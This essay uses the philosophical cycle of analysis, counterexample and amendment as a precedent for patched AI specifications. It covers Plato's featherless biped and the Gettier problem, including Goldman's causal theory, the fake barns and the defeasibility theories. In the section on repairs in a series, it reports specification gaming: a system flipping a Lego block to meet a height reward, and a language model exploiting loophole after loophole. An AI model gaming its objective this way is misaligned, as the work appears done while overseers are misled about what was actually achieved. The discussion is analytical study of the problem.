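# Analyses, counterexamples and amendments in philosophy as a precedent for patched AI specifications

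## What an analysis is and how a counterexample breaks it

In philosophy, an analysis states the conditions under which something counts as, for example, knowledge, a cause or a promise. Philosophers test an analysis against particular cases, many of them imaginary, and a case that does not fit is a counterexample. They usually respond to a counterexample by adding a clause to the analysis, and then someone looks for a counterexample to the amended version. Philosophers have repeatedly amended the analysis of knowledge since 1963, when Edmund Gettier described people who have a justified true belief but, in most readers' judgement, do not have knowledge. Since the late 1960s, they have done the same with principles about when someone may harm a few people to save a larger number.

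Philosophers have a joke verb for this habit, "to chisholm", which means to "make repeated small alterations in a definition or example". It appears in a collection of mock dictionary entries based on philosophers' names, edited by Daniel Dennett. The entry, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous reprinted in *The Philosophical Lexicon (updated)* (2025), gives the example of someone who starts with definition (d.8) and chisholms away at it until its label ends in a row of prime marks. Roderick Chisholm was among those who tried to repair the analysis of knowledge after Gettier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance.

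### Plato's definition of man

A condition is necessary for being human if every human meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is human. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003), the two notions are converses, so saying that having two feet is necessary for being human is the same as saying that being human is sufficient for having two feet. An analysis in the strict sense lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, so that something is human if and only if it meets all of them.

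The best-known ancient attempt at an analysis appears in *Vitae philosophorum* (translated 1925), Diogenes Laertius's collection of lives of the Greek philosophers. He reports that Plato defined man as a featherless two-footed animal and was applauded for it. Diogenes of Sinope, the Cynic, then plucked a fowl, carried it into the lecture-room and said, "Here is Plato's man." As a result, the definition gained the clause "having broad nails". Diogenes Laertius wrote centuries after the event and the story may be an invention, but it illustrates the whole pattern of analysis, counterexample and amendment.

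Plato's conditions for being human were being an animal, having two feet and having no feathers. The plucked fowl meets all three but is not human, so together they are not sufficient. Philosophers call such an analysis too weak, because it includes a case it should exclude. A man who has lost a leg is human but does not have two feet, so having two feet is not a necessary condition. The analysis is therefore also too strong, because it excludes a case it should include.

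Before Diogenes made his counterexample by plucking a chicken, every featherless biped in Athens may well have been human, and checking them all would have revealed no error in Plato's definition. Most philosophers would still say the definition was wrong. An analysis of knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, should hold in every possible case, so it can fail on a case that has never occurred. This is why philosophers can use invented stories as counterexamples, and why an imaginative critic is so hard to satisfy.

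Some people think the standard is too high. In *The Philosophical Method of Exception*, Peter Keeble points out that the definition of a sock as an article of clothing worn on the foot also covers stockings, and that defining jewellery as ornament leaves it unclear whether a watch counts, yet nobody minds. He asks why we should expect watertight definitions of knowledge or morality when we can't even give one for socks, since language is a rough tool that evolved for broad purposes. The answer probably depends on what the definition is for. A loose definition of "sock" does little harm as long as nobody stands to gain by exploiting it.

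### How a repair causes the opposite fault

Let H be the set of all possible humans and D the set of everything, actual or possible, that meets the definition. The definition is too weak if D contains something outside H, and too strong if H contains something outside D. A definition that is too weak needs a conjunct, a further condition joined by "and", which can only shrink D or leave it unchanged. A definition that is too strong needs either a disjunct, an alternative joined by "or", or an exception that waives one of the conditions. Either of these can only enlarge D or leave it unchanged.

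Adding a conjunct to the definition does no damage only if every human who met the old definition also meets the new condition, and adding a disjunct does no damage only if everything it newly admits is human. These conditions must hold in all possible cases, but the person who writes the clause usually checks it against only the one awkward case they have in mind.

The nails show how this can go. "Having broad nails" deals with the fowl, which has claws. But some people are born without nails, and the amended definition excludes them, although Plato's original did not. Suppose, then, that a Platonist loosens the clause to "having broad nails or no nails at all". The nailless people are back in. So is the fowl, if Diogenes pulls out its claws as well as its feathers. Two reasonable repairs, each of which handled the case that prompted it, have brought the definition back to its first fault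 by way of the opposite one. (A better repair might drop nails and feathers altogether and start from descent or anatomy, which is a reminder that adding a clause is only one of the things a theorist can do.)

The definition kept growing. Temple, in *Sextus Empiricus*, summarises the attack that Sextus, an ancient sceptic, made on a later version: a featherless, two-footed, flat-nailed animal "receptive of political science". Sextus had already objected to a rival definition of man, as a rational mortal animal receptive of thought and knowledge, because people are not reasoning at every moment and the list of attributes may therefore leave some of them out. He made the same complaint about the Platonic version. The complaint is not entirely fair, since "receptive" presumably refers to a capacity, and people keep their capacities when they are asleep. It has more force in the case of newborn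 babies and people with severe brain damage, for whom the political clause made the definition harder to meet, whatever it was meant to exclude.

### Imagined cases and verdicts

A thought experiment is a test of this sort carried out in imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes the common steps: we picture a situation, let it run or do something in it, see what happens and draw a conclusion. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies through, there was no edge, and if it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it, so he concluded that space is infinite. The example shows that thought experiments can mislead. A circle is finite but has no edge, and mathematicians have since learned to describe a space with both properties.

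In the cases that matter here, the last step before the conclusion is a verdict, the judgement people make about the case as described, such as "she does not know" or "he may not push". The philosopher Roy Sorensen, whose classification the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, calls one large class of thought experiments "necessity refuters" because they refute a statement by showing that something it rules out is possible. Gettier's cases belong in this class because the old analysis of knowledge ruled out justified true belief without knowledge.

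Counterexamples can also test moral principles, if we read the principles as analyses of when an act is permissible. A principle is too weak if it permits an act most people judge to be wrong, and too strong if it forbids an act they judge to be permissible. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up to find that music lovers have connected them, without their consent, to an unconscious violinist who will die unless he stays connected for nine months. The violinist is innocent and has a right to life. If it is always wrong to do what results in the death of such a person, then it is wrong to unhook him. Most readers judge that unhooking him is permissible, so the principle is too strong. Thomson responded by separating a right to life from a right to whatever one needs to stay alive, which the principle had run together. This is a better repair than adding broad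 nails, because the distinction makes sense independently of the violinist case.

A counterexample is a short argument with three premises: the case is possible, it meets the conditions in the analysis, and the verdict on it is correct. It shows that the analysis is false only if all three are true. Moti Mizrahi, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, concludes that a counterexample by itself establishes only that either the theory or some auxiliary assumption is false. This hardly matters for the fowl in the lecture-room, because nobody will doubt that it is not a man. With a strange enough story about knowledge or killing, the verdict may be the weakest premise.

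### Reflective equilibrium

Someone who faces a clash between a principle and a verdict can therefore change either one. The best-known account of how to choose is reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls set out in 1971. According to *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a university seminar handout, a person starts with their initial moral judgements, filters them to get considered judgements, and then proposes principles to go with them. For Rawls, a considered judgement is one that a person makes when reasonably well informed, calm and without a stake in the answer. If the principles and judgements still disagree, the person revises one or the other until they fit.

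A philosopher faced with a counterexample can add a clause to the principle to save the verdict, or keep the principle and give up the verdict ("biting the bullet"). A Platonist could have kept the definition of man by accepting that the fowl was a man. That would be absurd, but giving up a verdict in ethics often isn't, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* counts it as an ordinary part of the method. Rawls treated even his firmest convictions, such as the wrongness of racial discrimination, as only "provisional fixed points".

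In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person matches principles to the judgements they started with and allows only minor changes to those judgements. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from other fields, and may have to give up any judgement. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish this process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that arguments about a principle generate variants of it, which attract their own arguments and lead to further variants, "and so on".

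It helps, then, to distinguish equilibrium, the target state, from the process of adjustment that aims at it. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) does this in a formal model in which an agent's commitments and a theory adjust to each other step by step. In computer simulations, this process can improve the commitments the agent began with. That is encouraging, but success in a simulation does not show whether a real community of philosophers, with an open-ended supply of new cases, is getting any closer to equilibrium.

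### Repairs in a series

A patched specification is an objective or rule for an AI system to which the designers have added exclusions or penalties after each failure they observed. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a learning system that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over. Like the plucked fowl, the flipped block meets the stated condition but is not what anybody meant. A fuller specification, they write, would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These are extra conjuncts, and the additions may never end, since a system that can no longer use one trick may switch to the most similar trick that the new wording misses. When Liu, Mou and colleagues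 (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, added a written patch for every loophole a language model exploited, the cycle of loopholes and patches did not stabilize. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, makes the connection starting from philosophy, and treats testing an analysis on unusual cases as a tool for extending human concepts to unfamiliar situations. If the problems really are alike, philosophers have been studying them for much longer. But they may be less alike than they look, because a philosopher's critic wants to show that the wording is wrong, while an AI system under training is only searching for a higher score.

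One question about any such series of repairs is whether each amendment creates a new counterexample or is merely followed by one. People without nails are a counterexample to the definition with the nail clause but not to Plato's original, so the amendment created that problem. The one-legged man was already a counterexample to the original, and the amendment failed to fix that. If most of the counterexamples are left over like his, that suggests the theorists are still working through the original definition's problems, but if most are new, the added clauses are at fault.

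A series of analyses can converge even if every amendment leaves a further error. The numbers 3, 3.1, 3.14 and 3.141 are all wrong as values of pi, but each is closer than the last. For these histories, a series converges if later amendments become smaller and rarer and the theory handles cases it was not built to fit.

An amendment is small if it leaves the central idea in place and changes the result in few cases. It is harder to judge whether counterexamples have become rare, because that depends on how hard people are looking. If counterexamples stop appearing after everyone has moved on to another subject, that is no evidence of convergence. The amended analysis must also handle fresh cases, because anyone can fit the old ones. "A featherless two-footed animal, other than the bird Diogenes brought in" agrees with every verdict in the story so far, but it would count the next plucked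 bird as human.

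## Gettier and the first repairs, 1963 to 1976

The analysis of knowledge that Gettier attacked in 1963 has three conditions. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if

1. P is true,
2. S believes P, and
3. S is justified in believing P.

A person can know something only if it is true and they believe it. Nobody knows that 84 is prime, for example, because it isn't. The third condition, justification, excludes lucky guesses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William believes for no reason that a coin will land tails. If it does, William guessed correctly but didn't know the outcome in advance. To be justified in this sense, a person needs good evidence for the belief, but need not have defended it to anyone.

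### Gettier's two cases

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued in three pages that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good evidence for it, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted.

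In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember and has just offered him a ride in one. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks Barcelona at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, since an either-or statement is true if one half of it is true. In fact Jones is driving a rented Ford and doesn't own one, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Here too, Smith has a justified true belief, and most readers judge that he does not know.

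Gettier stated two assumptions before he gave the cases. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is about the job and the Ford. The second is that if a person is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, that person is also justified in believing Q. Smith is therefore justified in believing the true conclusions he deduces from his false beliefs.

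Giving up the second assumption would not save the analysis. Bertrand Russell had already described someone who looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right, and that case does not depend on a clever deduction. Giving up the first would save the analysis, but people would then be justified only in beliefs that could not be false. Smith would not be justified, but neither would most people in most of what they think they know.

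### A recent analysis

The stricter view may have a better claim to be the traditional one. Dutant (2015) argues in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis* that nearly all Western philosophers until the mid-twentieth century thought that to know something is to have a belief with a mark of truth. Such a mark is a feature that only true beliefs can have and that an attentive person can always detect. Gettier's cases don't refute this view, because nothing Smith can detect guarantees that he is right, and so the view doesn't count his belief as knowledge. But hardly any belief has such a mark, so the view implies that people know very little. Norman Malcolm, A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm rejected that conclusion, and in the 1950s they defended the idea that truth plus fallible justification is enough. If Dutant is right, justified true belief was itself a repair to an analysis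 that was too strong, and the repair made the analysis vulnerable to Gettier's cases.

Dutant offers this as a deliberately broad hypothesis. The part about the twentieth century has better evidence. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry stated that critics of the justified-true-belief analysis were the first to articulate it. The current version claims only that they did most of the articulating, and Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, gives good reason to prefer this weaker claim. Ayer, who was not a critic of the analysis, proposed in a 1947 lecture that when a person knows P, the person has certain dispositions, P is true and there is good evidence for P. A. D. Woozley published a similar list of conditions in 1949, and in 1952 Gilbert Ryle remarked on "quite a vogue" for such definitions. The label "traditional" came later. Dutant notes that Chisholm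 presented the analysis as his own suggestion in 1957, called it common in 1966 and called it traditional in 1977.

The analysis, in roughly its modern form, was about sixteen years old when Gettier published his cases. The method of testing it was not much older. In a 1952 paper, Malcolm told several versions of a story about whether a gorge would have water in it. He changed details such as whether the speaker had a reason for thinking so, to see when people would say that the speaker knew. Gettier had been a graduate student at Cornell, where Malcolm taught, and Verhaegh describes him as first and foremost Malcolm's student. Stories like Gettier's are much older. Around the year 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara imagined people who mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot and find real water there under a rock. But such stories had not been a standard test for a definition of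 this form, which probably helps explain why the analysis looked safe.

### Bans on false grounds

Smith's reasoning relies on a falsehood in both of Gettier's cases, and the natural repair is to forbid that. Michael Clark did so in December 1963, six months after Gettier's paper. According to Goldman's *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967), Clark required that each of a person's grounds for P be true, as well as the grounds for those grounds, and so on back. Smith's grounds include the false proposition that Jones will get the job in one case and that Jones owns a Ford in the other, so on Clark's analysis he does not know.

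John Turk Saunders and Narayan Champawat replied in 1964 that the clause was too weak. In their story, Brown, whom Smith knows to be reliable, tells Smith that Jones has always owned a Ford. The next day Jones sells the car and buys a Volkswagen, and an hour later he wins another Ford in a raffle. Smith still believes that Jones owns a Ford. The belief is true, and so is every ground that Saunders and Champawat mention, but Smith does not know that Jones owns one. Goldman thought Clark could answer this case, because Smith presumably also assumes that Jones's owning a Ford yesterday will result in his owning one today, and that assumption is false. The reply is fair, but it counts unspoken assumptions as grounds, and almost everyone has some false assumptions behind almost everything they know.

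That makes the opposite complaint, that Clark's analysis excludes real knowledge, more serious. Keith Lehrer described a man named Smith who believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because he believes that two colleagues, Jones and Brown, each own one. He knows that Jones does, but he is wrong about Brown. Since one of his grounds is false, Clark's analysis implies that he doesn't know that someone in the office owns a Ford, though he clearly does. Goldman adds the case of a person who relies on seventeen background assumptions, one of which is false, when the other sixteen are enough to support the conclusion.

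Both cases suggest a looser clause, that none of the person's *essential* grounds may be false. A ground is essential if the justification would fail without it. In the office case, Smith would still have the belief about Jones without the belief about Brown, so the clause correctly allows knowledge. In Gettier's second case, Smith seems to have no grounds left without the belief that Jones owns a Ford, so the clause correctly rules knowledge out.

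The looser clause is still too weak. *The Gettier Literature* (2007), a course handout, describes a case of Lehrer's in which Smith's colleague Nogot drives a Ford and has ownership papers for it, but is a faker and owns no Ford. Someone else in the office, Haveit, does own one, but Smith doesn't know this. If Smith reasons from "Nogot owns a Ford" to "someone in my office owns a Ford", he relies on a falsehood, so the clause rules that he lacks knowledge. Richard Feldman changed the premise. In his version, Smith reasons from the proposition that there is someone in the office whom he has seen driving a Ford, who has shown him ownership papers, and so on. This premise is true. Smith's conclusion is still true by luck, but it no longer rests on any apparent falsehood.

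Chisholm's sheep example, from 1966, is a different kind of problem for the clause. You look into a field, see what looks exactly like a sheep and believe that there is a sheep in the field. You are actually looking at a dog disguised as a sheep, but there is a real sheep out of sight behind a hill. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, the belief occurs to you instantly and you don't seem to infer it from anything. *The Gettier Literature* describes an observer who first believes "that animal in the field is a sheep" and then deduces that there is a sheep in the field, so the reasoning again includes a false premise. A defender of the clause could insist that everyone who sees a sheep reasons in the second way, perhaps without noticing, but that isn't a very plausible account of seeing, and it again counts unspoken assumptions as grounds.

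People also seem to gain knowledge from false premises that they do rely on. Ted Warfield, in *Knowledge from Falsehood* (2005), gave the example of a speaker who counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He counted one person twice because that person changed seats, so there are really 52. His premise is false, and his inference fails without it. Yet surely he knows that he has enough handouts, so the clause is too strong as well as too weak.

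The usual defence is that the speaker knows despite the false premise, because his count also supports the vaguer truth that roughly fifty people came. That truth is enough for the conclusion, so the exact figure was never essential. But the same defence applies to Smith. His evidence about Nogot also supports a truth, the one in Feldman's version, which is enough to justify the conclusion that someone in the office owns a Ford. If a false ground is harmless whenever the evidence supports a true replacement, then Smith's false belief about Nogot is harmless and he knows after all. This reading of "essential" therefore admits the kind of case that philosophers wanted the ban to exclude. The clause was supposed to explain why Smith is right by luck and the speaker isn't.

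### Goldman's causal theory

Goldman looked for the fault outside Smith's reasoning. Smith believes that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. This is true because Brown is in Barcelona, but that fact has nothing to do with why Smith believes it. If Smith had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, he might well have known it. Goldman therefore proposed that S knows P if and only if the fact that P is causally connected in an "appropriate" way with S's believing P. The appropriate ways include perception, memory, and causal chains that the person correctly reconstructs by well-supported inferences.

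His main example is a volcano that erupts and leaves lava around the countryside. Centuries later, someone sees the lava, concludes that the mountain erupted, and so knows that it did. Now suppose that after the eruption a man removes all the lava, and that a century later another man, who has never heard of the eruption, puts lava in the same places to make it look as if there had been one. The observer has the same evidence and true belief, but does not know that the mountain erupted, because the eruption played no part in producing the belief.

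The fact need not cause the belief, or nobody could know anything about the future. A common cause of both is enough. Suppose a man tells you on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday, and he goes. His intention caused both your belief and his trip, so you knew he would go. If he changes his mind and a kidnapper forces him downtown at gunpoint, your belief was still true, but you did not know he would go.

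Goldman saw that a causal chain is not sufficient for knowledge. Suppose a reporter sees an event and writes it up correctly, but a misprint adds the word "not" and a careless reader overlooks it. The event caused the reader's true belief, but the reader is wrong about how the story got into the paper. Goldman's analysis excludes this reader because it requires a person to reconstruct all the important links in the chain correctly. He admitted that it was hard to give a general test of which links are important.

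This theory handled some cases it was not built for. In the next article in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*, Brian Skyrms describes a pyromaniac who has excellent evidence that his match will light. The match is impure and lights only because of a rare burst of radiation at the moment he strikes it. Goldman's requirement gives the accepted verdict that the pyromaniac does not know the match will light, because he is mistaken about what will make it light.

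Like Clark, Goldman added a condition to the old analysis. But he also dropped one, at least on a popular reading of that analysis, which required a person who knows something to be able to give evidence for it. Many people know that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 but have forgotten where they learned it. On Goldman's account, memory has preserved their knowledge even though they can no longer justify it.

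Mathematics was a problem from the start because numbers, on most views, don't cause anything, so a causal condition would rule out knowing that 7 is prime. Goldman limited his analysis to empirical propositions and said that the traditional analysis was adequate for the rest. It probably isn't adequate, because a student might derive a true theorem from a formula misprinted in a reliable textbook, and get the right answer only because a second misprint cancels the first. The student's belief would be justified and true but, like Smith's, it wouldn't be knowledge.

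Goldman needed a special rule for generalisations, because particular deaths cause the belief that all men are mortal, while the general fact does not itself cause it. His rule is that if x is logically related to y, and y is a cause of z, then x is a cause of z. The general fact is logically related to the particular deaths, so it counts as a cause of the belief. He used the same rule twice to deal with Lehrer's office example.

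Taken literally, the rule counts far too many facts as causes. In Gettier's second case, Jones's driving a Ford is a cause of Smith's belief. The combined fact that Jones is driving a Ford and Brown is in Barcelona is logically related to Jones's driving a Ford, so by the rule it is also a cause of the belief. The combined fact includes Brown's being in Barcelona, so it entails that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Applying the rule again makes this either-or fact a cause of Smith's belief, which gives Smith the connection he was supposed to lack. Goldman's analysis still excludes Smith, but only through the requirement of correct reconstruction, since Smith wrongly thinks that Jones was driving a Ford because he owned one. That requirement is close to a ban on false grounds. Goldman remarked that Clark's analysis would be almost equivalent to his own if Clark counted beliefs about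 causes among a person's grounds.

### The fake barns

Carl Ginet devised the best-known counterexample to a causal theory, and Goldman published it in 1976. Henry is driving through a county full of barn facades, which look exactly like barns from the road. He has no reason to suspect this. He happens to look at the only real barn in the county and believes that he sees a barn. The barn causes his belief through perception, the first item on Goldman's list of appropriate connections. He doesn't seem to infer the belief from anything false either. But if he had looked at almost any other "barn" along the road, he would have been wrong, and many philosophers judge that he does not know that he sees a barn.

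This verdict is weaker than the one on Smith. Smith's evidence concerns the wrong man's coins, whereas Henry is looking straight at a barn in good light. *The Gettier Literature* puts a question mark beside the verdict, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers do not count the story as a real Gettier case. Anyone who says that Henry knows can keep the causal theory as far as this case is concerned.

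Instead, Goldman was by 1976 among the first to propose that knowing requires a person to rule out the relevant alternatives, meaning the possibilities that matter in the situation. In Henry's county, a facade is a relevant alternative, and Henry can't tell it from a barn. The conditions proposed by Clark and by Goldman in 1967 concerned what a belief actually rested on or came from. The new condition also depends on what else might have been in front of the person, so it needs some account of which possibilities matter.

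### New faults and old ones

Beginning in 1964, other philosophers tried to repair the analysis by looking for truths that would undermine a person's justification if the person learned them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hundreds of articles and sections of books took up Gettier's idea. In 1983 Robert Shope published a book-length survey of the attempted repairs, *The Analysis of Knowing*.

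Clark's clause and the ban on essential false grounds each add a condition to justified true belief, as "broad nails" did to Plato's definition of a human. An added condition can only exclude cases, so any case these analyses wrongly count as knowledge is an old error that justified true belief also made. They make a new error only when they exclude someone whom justified true belief rightly counted as knowing. Goldman replaced the old conditions, so his theory could have made new errors of both kinds. The fake barn case is still an old error, because Henry's belief is justified and true.

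| Clause | Case it handles | Case that breaks it | Direction | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The belief is justified | William's coin toss | Gettier's ten coins; Ford or Barcelona | Too weak | New, if Dutant is right |
| Every ground is true (Clark) | Both Gettier cases | Two supposed Ford owners in one office (Lehrer) | Too strong | New |
| No essential ground is false | The two supposed Ford owners | Nogot with a true premise (Feldman); perhaps the sheep (Chisholm) | Too weak | Old |
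| No essential ground is false | The two supposed Ford owners | The miscounted audience (Warfield) | Too strong | New |
| The fact and the belief have an appropriate causal connection (Goldman) | Ford or Barcelona; the replaced lava | The fake barns (Ginet) | Too weak | Old |
| The same, applied to all truths | The same | Knowing that 7 is prime | Too strong | New |

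## Knowledge as undefeated belief, from 1964

In each of Gettier's cases, Smith would give up his belief if he learned one more fact, such as that Jones's Ford is rented. Such a fact is a defeater, a true proposition that would destroy a person's justification if they added it to their evidence. From 1964, some philosophers proposed that knowledge is justified true belief without a defeater.

The idea of defeasibility came from law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took the word "defeasible" from property law and applied it to contracts, which can meet all the usual conditions and still be void because of fraud or incapacity. In *Defeasibility Theories of Knowledge*, Levy (1977) called defeasibility theories the most popular approach to replacing the old analysis. His list of them starts with a paper Ernest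 Sosa published in October 1964.

### The simple condition

Let *e* be the evidence on which S believes *p*. The simplest version keeps truth, belief and justification and adds a fourth condition:

4. There is no true proposition *d* such that *e* and *d* together fail to justify believing *p*.

In Gettier's first case, *p* is that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and *e* is the president's assurance that Jones would get it, together with Smith's count of Jones's coins. Let *d* be the truth that Jones will not get the job. Someone who had both *e* and *d* would have no idea who was getting the job or how many coins he had. So *d* is a defeater, and Smith does not know *p*.

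The condition also gives the accepted verdict in cases that broke the earlier repairs. In Feldman's version, Smith reasons only from truths about a colleague he has seen driving a Ford, but learning that the colleague owns no Ford would still ruin his justification. The speaker who counted 53 people instead of 52 keeps his justification, because even after learning that he had miscounted he would have good reason to think that 100 handouts were enough. Henry's justification, in the county of fake barns, is defeated by the fact that nearly everything there that looks like a barn isn't one. Goldman published that case twelve years after Sosa's paper, so the condition's success with it is some evidence that the idea works beyond the cases that prompted it.

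Some philosophers, though, state the condition by asking what S would be justified in believing if S were justified in believing *d*. Richard Feldman imagined a man, also called Smith, who sits in his study with the radio off and knows that it is off. A station happens to be playing a Neil Diamond song. Smith could only have learned this by having the radio on, and then he would not have been justified in believing that it was off. On this wording, the fact about the song prevents him from knowing that his radio is off. De Almeida and Fett (2016), in *Defeasibility and Gettierization*, accept that the case refutes the wording. They reply that the test is to add *d* to the evidence Smith actually has and change nothing else. His evidence would then still include the silence in his study, so he would still be justified in believing that the radio is off.

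### Tom Grabit and his mother

Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson published the best-known counterexample to the simple condition in 1969. You see Tom Grabit, whom you know well, slip a library book under his coat and leave. You correctly believe that Tom stole a book. Unknown to you, his mother has said that Tom was abroad that day and that his identical twin, John, was at the library. But she is deluded, and John does not exist.

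Most people judge that you know Tom stole the book. But his mother did say these things, and what you saw, combined with the fact that she said them, does not justify believing that Tom was the thief. The simple condition is therefore too strong. This fault is new, because the old analysis got this case right.

Mrs Grabit's statement is a misleading defeater, because it counts against your belief only by suggesting something false. Anyone can construct a truth that does this to almost any belief that is less than certain. Suppose your evidence leaves a 1 in 100 chance that Tom is innocent, and that ticket 483,202 has just won an unrelated lottery with a million tickets. Then it is true that either Tom is innocent or ticket 483,202 won. If you learned only that statement, the probability that Tom stole the book would fall from 99 per cent to about 1 in 10,000, because his innocence would be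 by far the likelier way for the statement to be true. If justification requires high probability, people know very little under the simple condition.

Lehrer and Paxson's amendment starts from a difference between Tom's case and the case of Nogot, the colleague who pretends to own a Ford. You had no beliefs about what Mrs Grabit had said, so your justification did not depend on her having kept quiet. Smith's justification did depend on Nogot's owning a Ford. As Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge: Undefeated JTB"*, sets out their definition, a proposition *q* defeats S's justification only if

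- *q* is true,
- *e* and *q* together do not completely justify believing *p*, and
- S is completely justified in believing that *q* is false.

Lehrer and Paxson saw that this was not enough. Suppose you have good reason to believe that you were born in Miami, but you weren't. The conjunction "I was not born in Miami, and Mrs Grabit said that Tom was abroad" is then true and undermines your belief about Tom. You are also justified in believing it false, because you are justified in believing its first half false. A mistake about your birthplace would thus prevent you from knowing who stole the book. They added that *q* is a defeater only if S is also completely justified in believing false every logical consequence of *q* that would undermine the belief. "Mrs Grabit said that Tom was abroad" is such a consequence, and you have no reason to disbelieve it, so the conjunction no longer counts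 as a defeater.

The longer definition still fails if you have evidence about the mother. Suppose the family's lawyer has credibly told you that neither the mother nor anyone else has said anything about where Tom was. You are then justified in believing that she never made her statement, so the definition again counts the statement as a defeater and implies that you don't know Tom stole the book, even though the lawyer's remark has nothing to do with what you saw in the library.

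The definition can also be too weak. In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You?*, Barker (1976) considers a version in which Tom has an identical twin who was in the library at the time, and judges that the witness does not know that Tom was the thief. But under the definition, the twin counts as a defeater only if the witness is completely justified in believing that there was no such twin. A witness who knew Tom's family might be justified in believing this, but one who only recognised Tom by sight probably would not be, and the definition would then credit the second witness with knowledge because they had less evidence.

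Hauptli also reports that the philosopher Ralph Baergen objects to the word "completely" because people rarely, if ever, have the highest possible degree of justification. If a lower degree is enough, the analysis needs to specify which.

### Truths that cancel other truths

Another way to respond to the Mrs Grabit case is to add the fact that she is deluded. What you saw plus her statement does not justify your belief, but adding that fact restores the justification. Perhaps a defeater matters only if no further truth defeats it. Turri (2012), in *In Gettier's wake*, calls S's evidence *e* for *p* "ultimately undefeated" if, for every truth *d* such that *e* and *d* fail to justify *p*, there is a further truth *d\** such that *e*, *d* and *d\** together do justify *p*.

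But a further truth can reverse the result again. Suppose a hospital letter states that a Mrs Grabit has fully recovered from her delusions. Once we add that this letter exists, her story becomes credible again. If we then add that the letter is about a different Mrs Grabit, the story is no longer credible. All these propositions are true, and your belief alternately loses and regains its support as each is added. It would be arbitrary to stop after the first reversal or the second.

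The obvious remedy, adding all truths to the evidence, produces a condition that excludes no justified true belief. If *p* is true, then *p* is among the truths added, and evidence that includes *p* supports *p*.

Turri shows that the problem arises well before all the truths are added to the evidence. In his version of the Nogot case, a teacher called Dr Lamb believes that one of her students owns a Lamborghini, because a student called Linus drives one, has shown her the title and has let her drive it. Linus is pretending, and the car belongs to a cousin with the same name and birthday. But another student does own a Lamborghini. The fact that Linus owns no Lamborghini is a defeater, but once the fact that the other student owns one is added, the total evidence supports Dr Lamb's conclusion again. Her evidence therefore counts as ultimately undefeated, although most people judge that she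 does not know. De Almeida and Fett, who defend the defeasibility approach, agree that this formulation would turn every Gettier case into knowledge, so the exception that readmitted the Grabit case also admits the cases that the condition was meant to exclude.

### Restored and replaced justifications

Peter Klein, the approach's leading defender, tried to distinguish the fact about Mrs Grabit's delusion from the fact about the young woman's car. As de Almeida and Fett explain his account, a misleading defeater always undermines justification by supporting a falsehood. Mrs Grabit's statement supports the false proposition that the thief was Tom's twin, which conflicts with your belief. The truth that there is no twin contradicts that falsehood, leaving your original evidence as good as it was and, in Klein's terms, restoring your justification.

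Nothing restores Dr Lamb's justification. "Linus owns no Lamborghini" is a genuine defeater because it contradicts what she is relying on without depending on any falsehood. The young woman's car does not make Linus an owner. It would give Dr Lamb a new justification if she knew about it, but she doesn't. De Almeida and Fett argue that Turri's objection fails because it ignores this distinction, which Klein had drawn more than thirty years earlier.

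Barker's theory uses a similar distinction. He proposed that a justified true belief that *p* is knowledge if and only if the person could learn any other truth, perhaps as part of a fuller story, and still justifiably believe it "solely on the same basis as before". This avoids the trivial result because the car in the back row would be a new basis for the belief.

It can be hard to tell whether a justification is new. In Barker's version with the real twin, the twin was in another part of the library. A witness who learned the whole story could again be confident that Tom was the thief. Barker says that this justification would be new, because merely seeing Tom could not rule out the twin. The witness in the original case also needs an extra fact, that the mother is deluded, but Barker says that the old justification survives there. The difference is probably that learning of the delusion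 removes a reason for doubt, while learning where the twin was eliminates a suspect.

That difference becomes harder to apply as the story changes. Suppose the twin never reached the library because he had a car accident on the way. Or suppose the accident happened a thousand miles away, three days before the theft, and killed him. Barker finds it unclear both whether the witness knows and whether the original justification would survive the whole truth. He takes this match as evidence for his theory, since a good analysis of a vague word should be vague in the same cases. But the match may only show that people decide whether the justification survives by first asking whether the witness knows.

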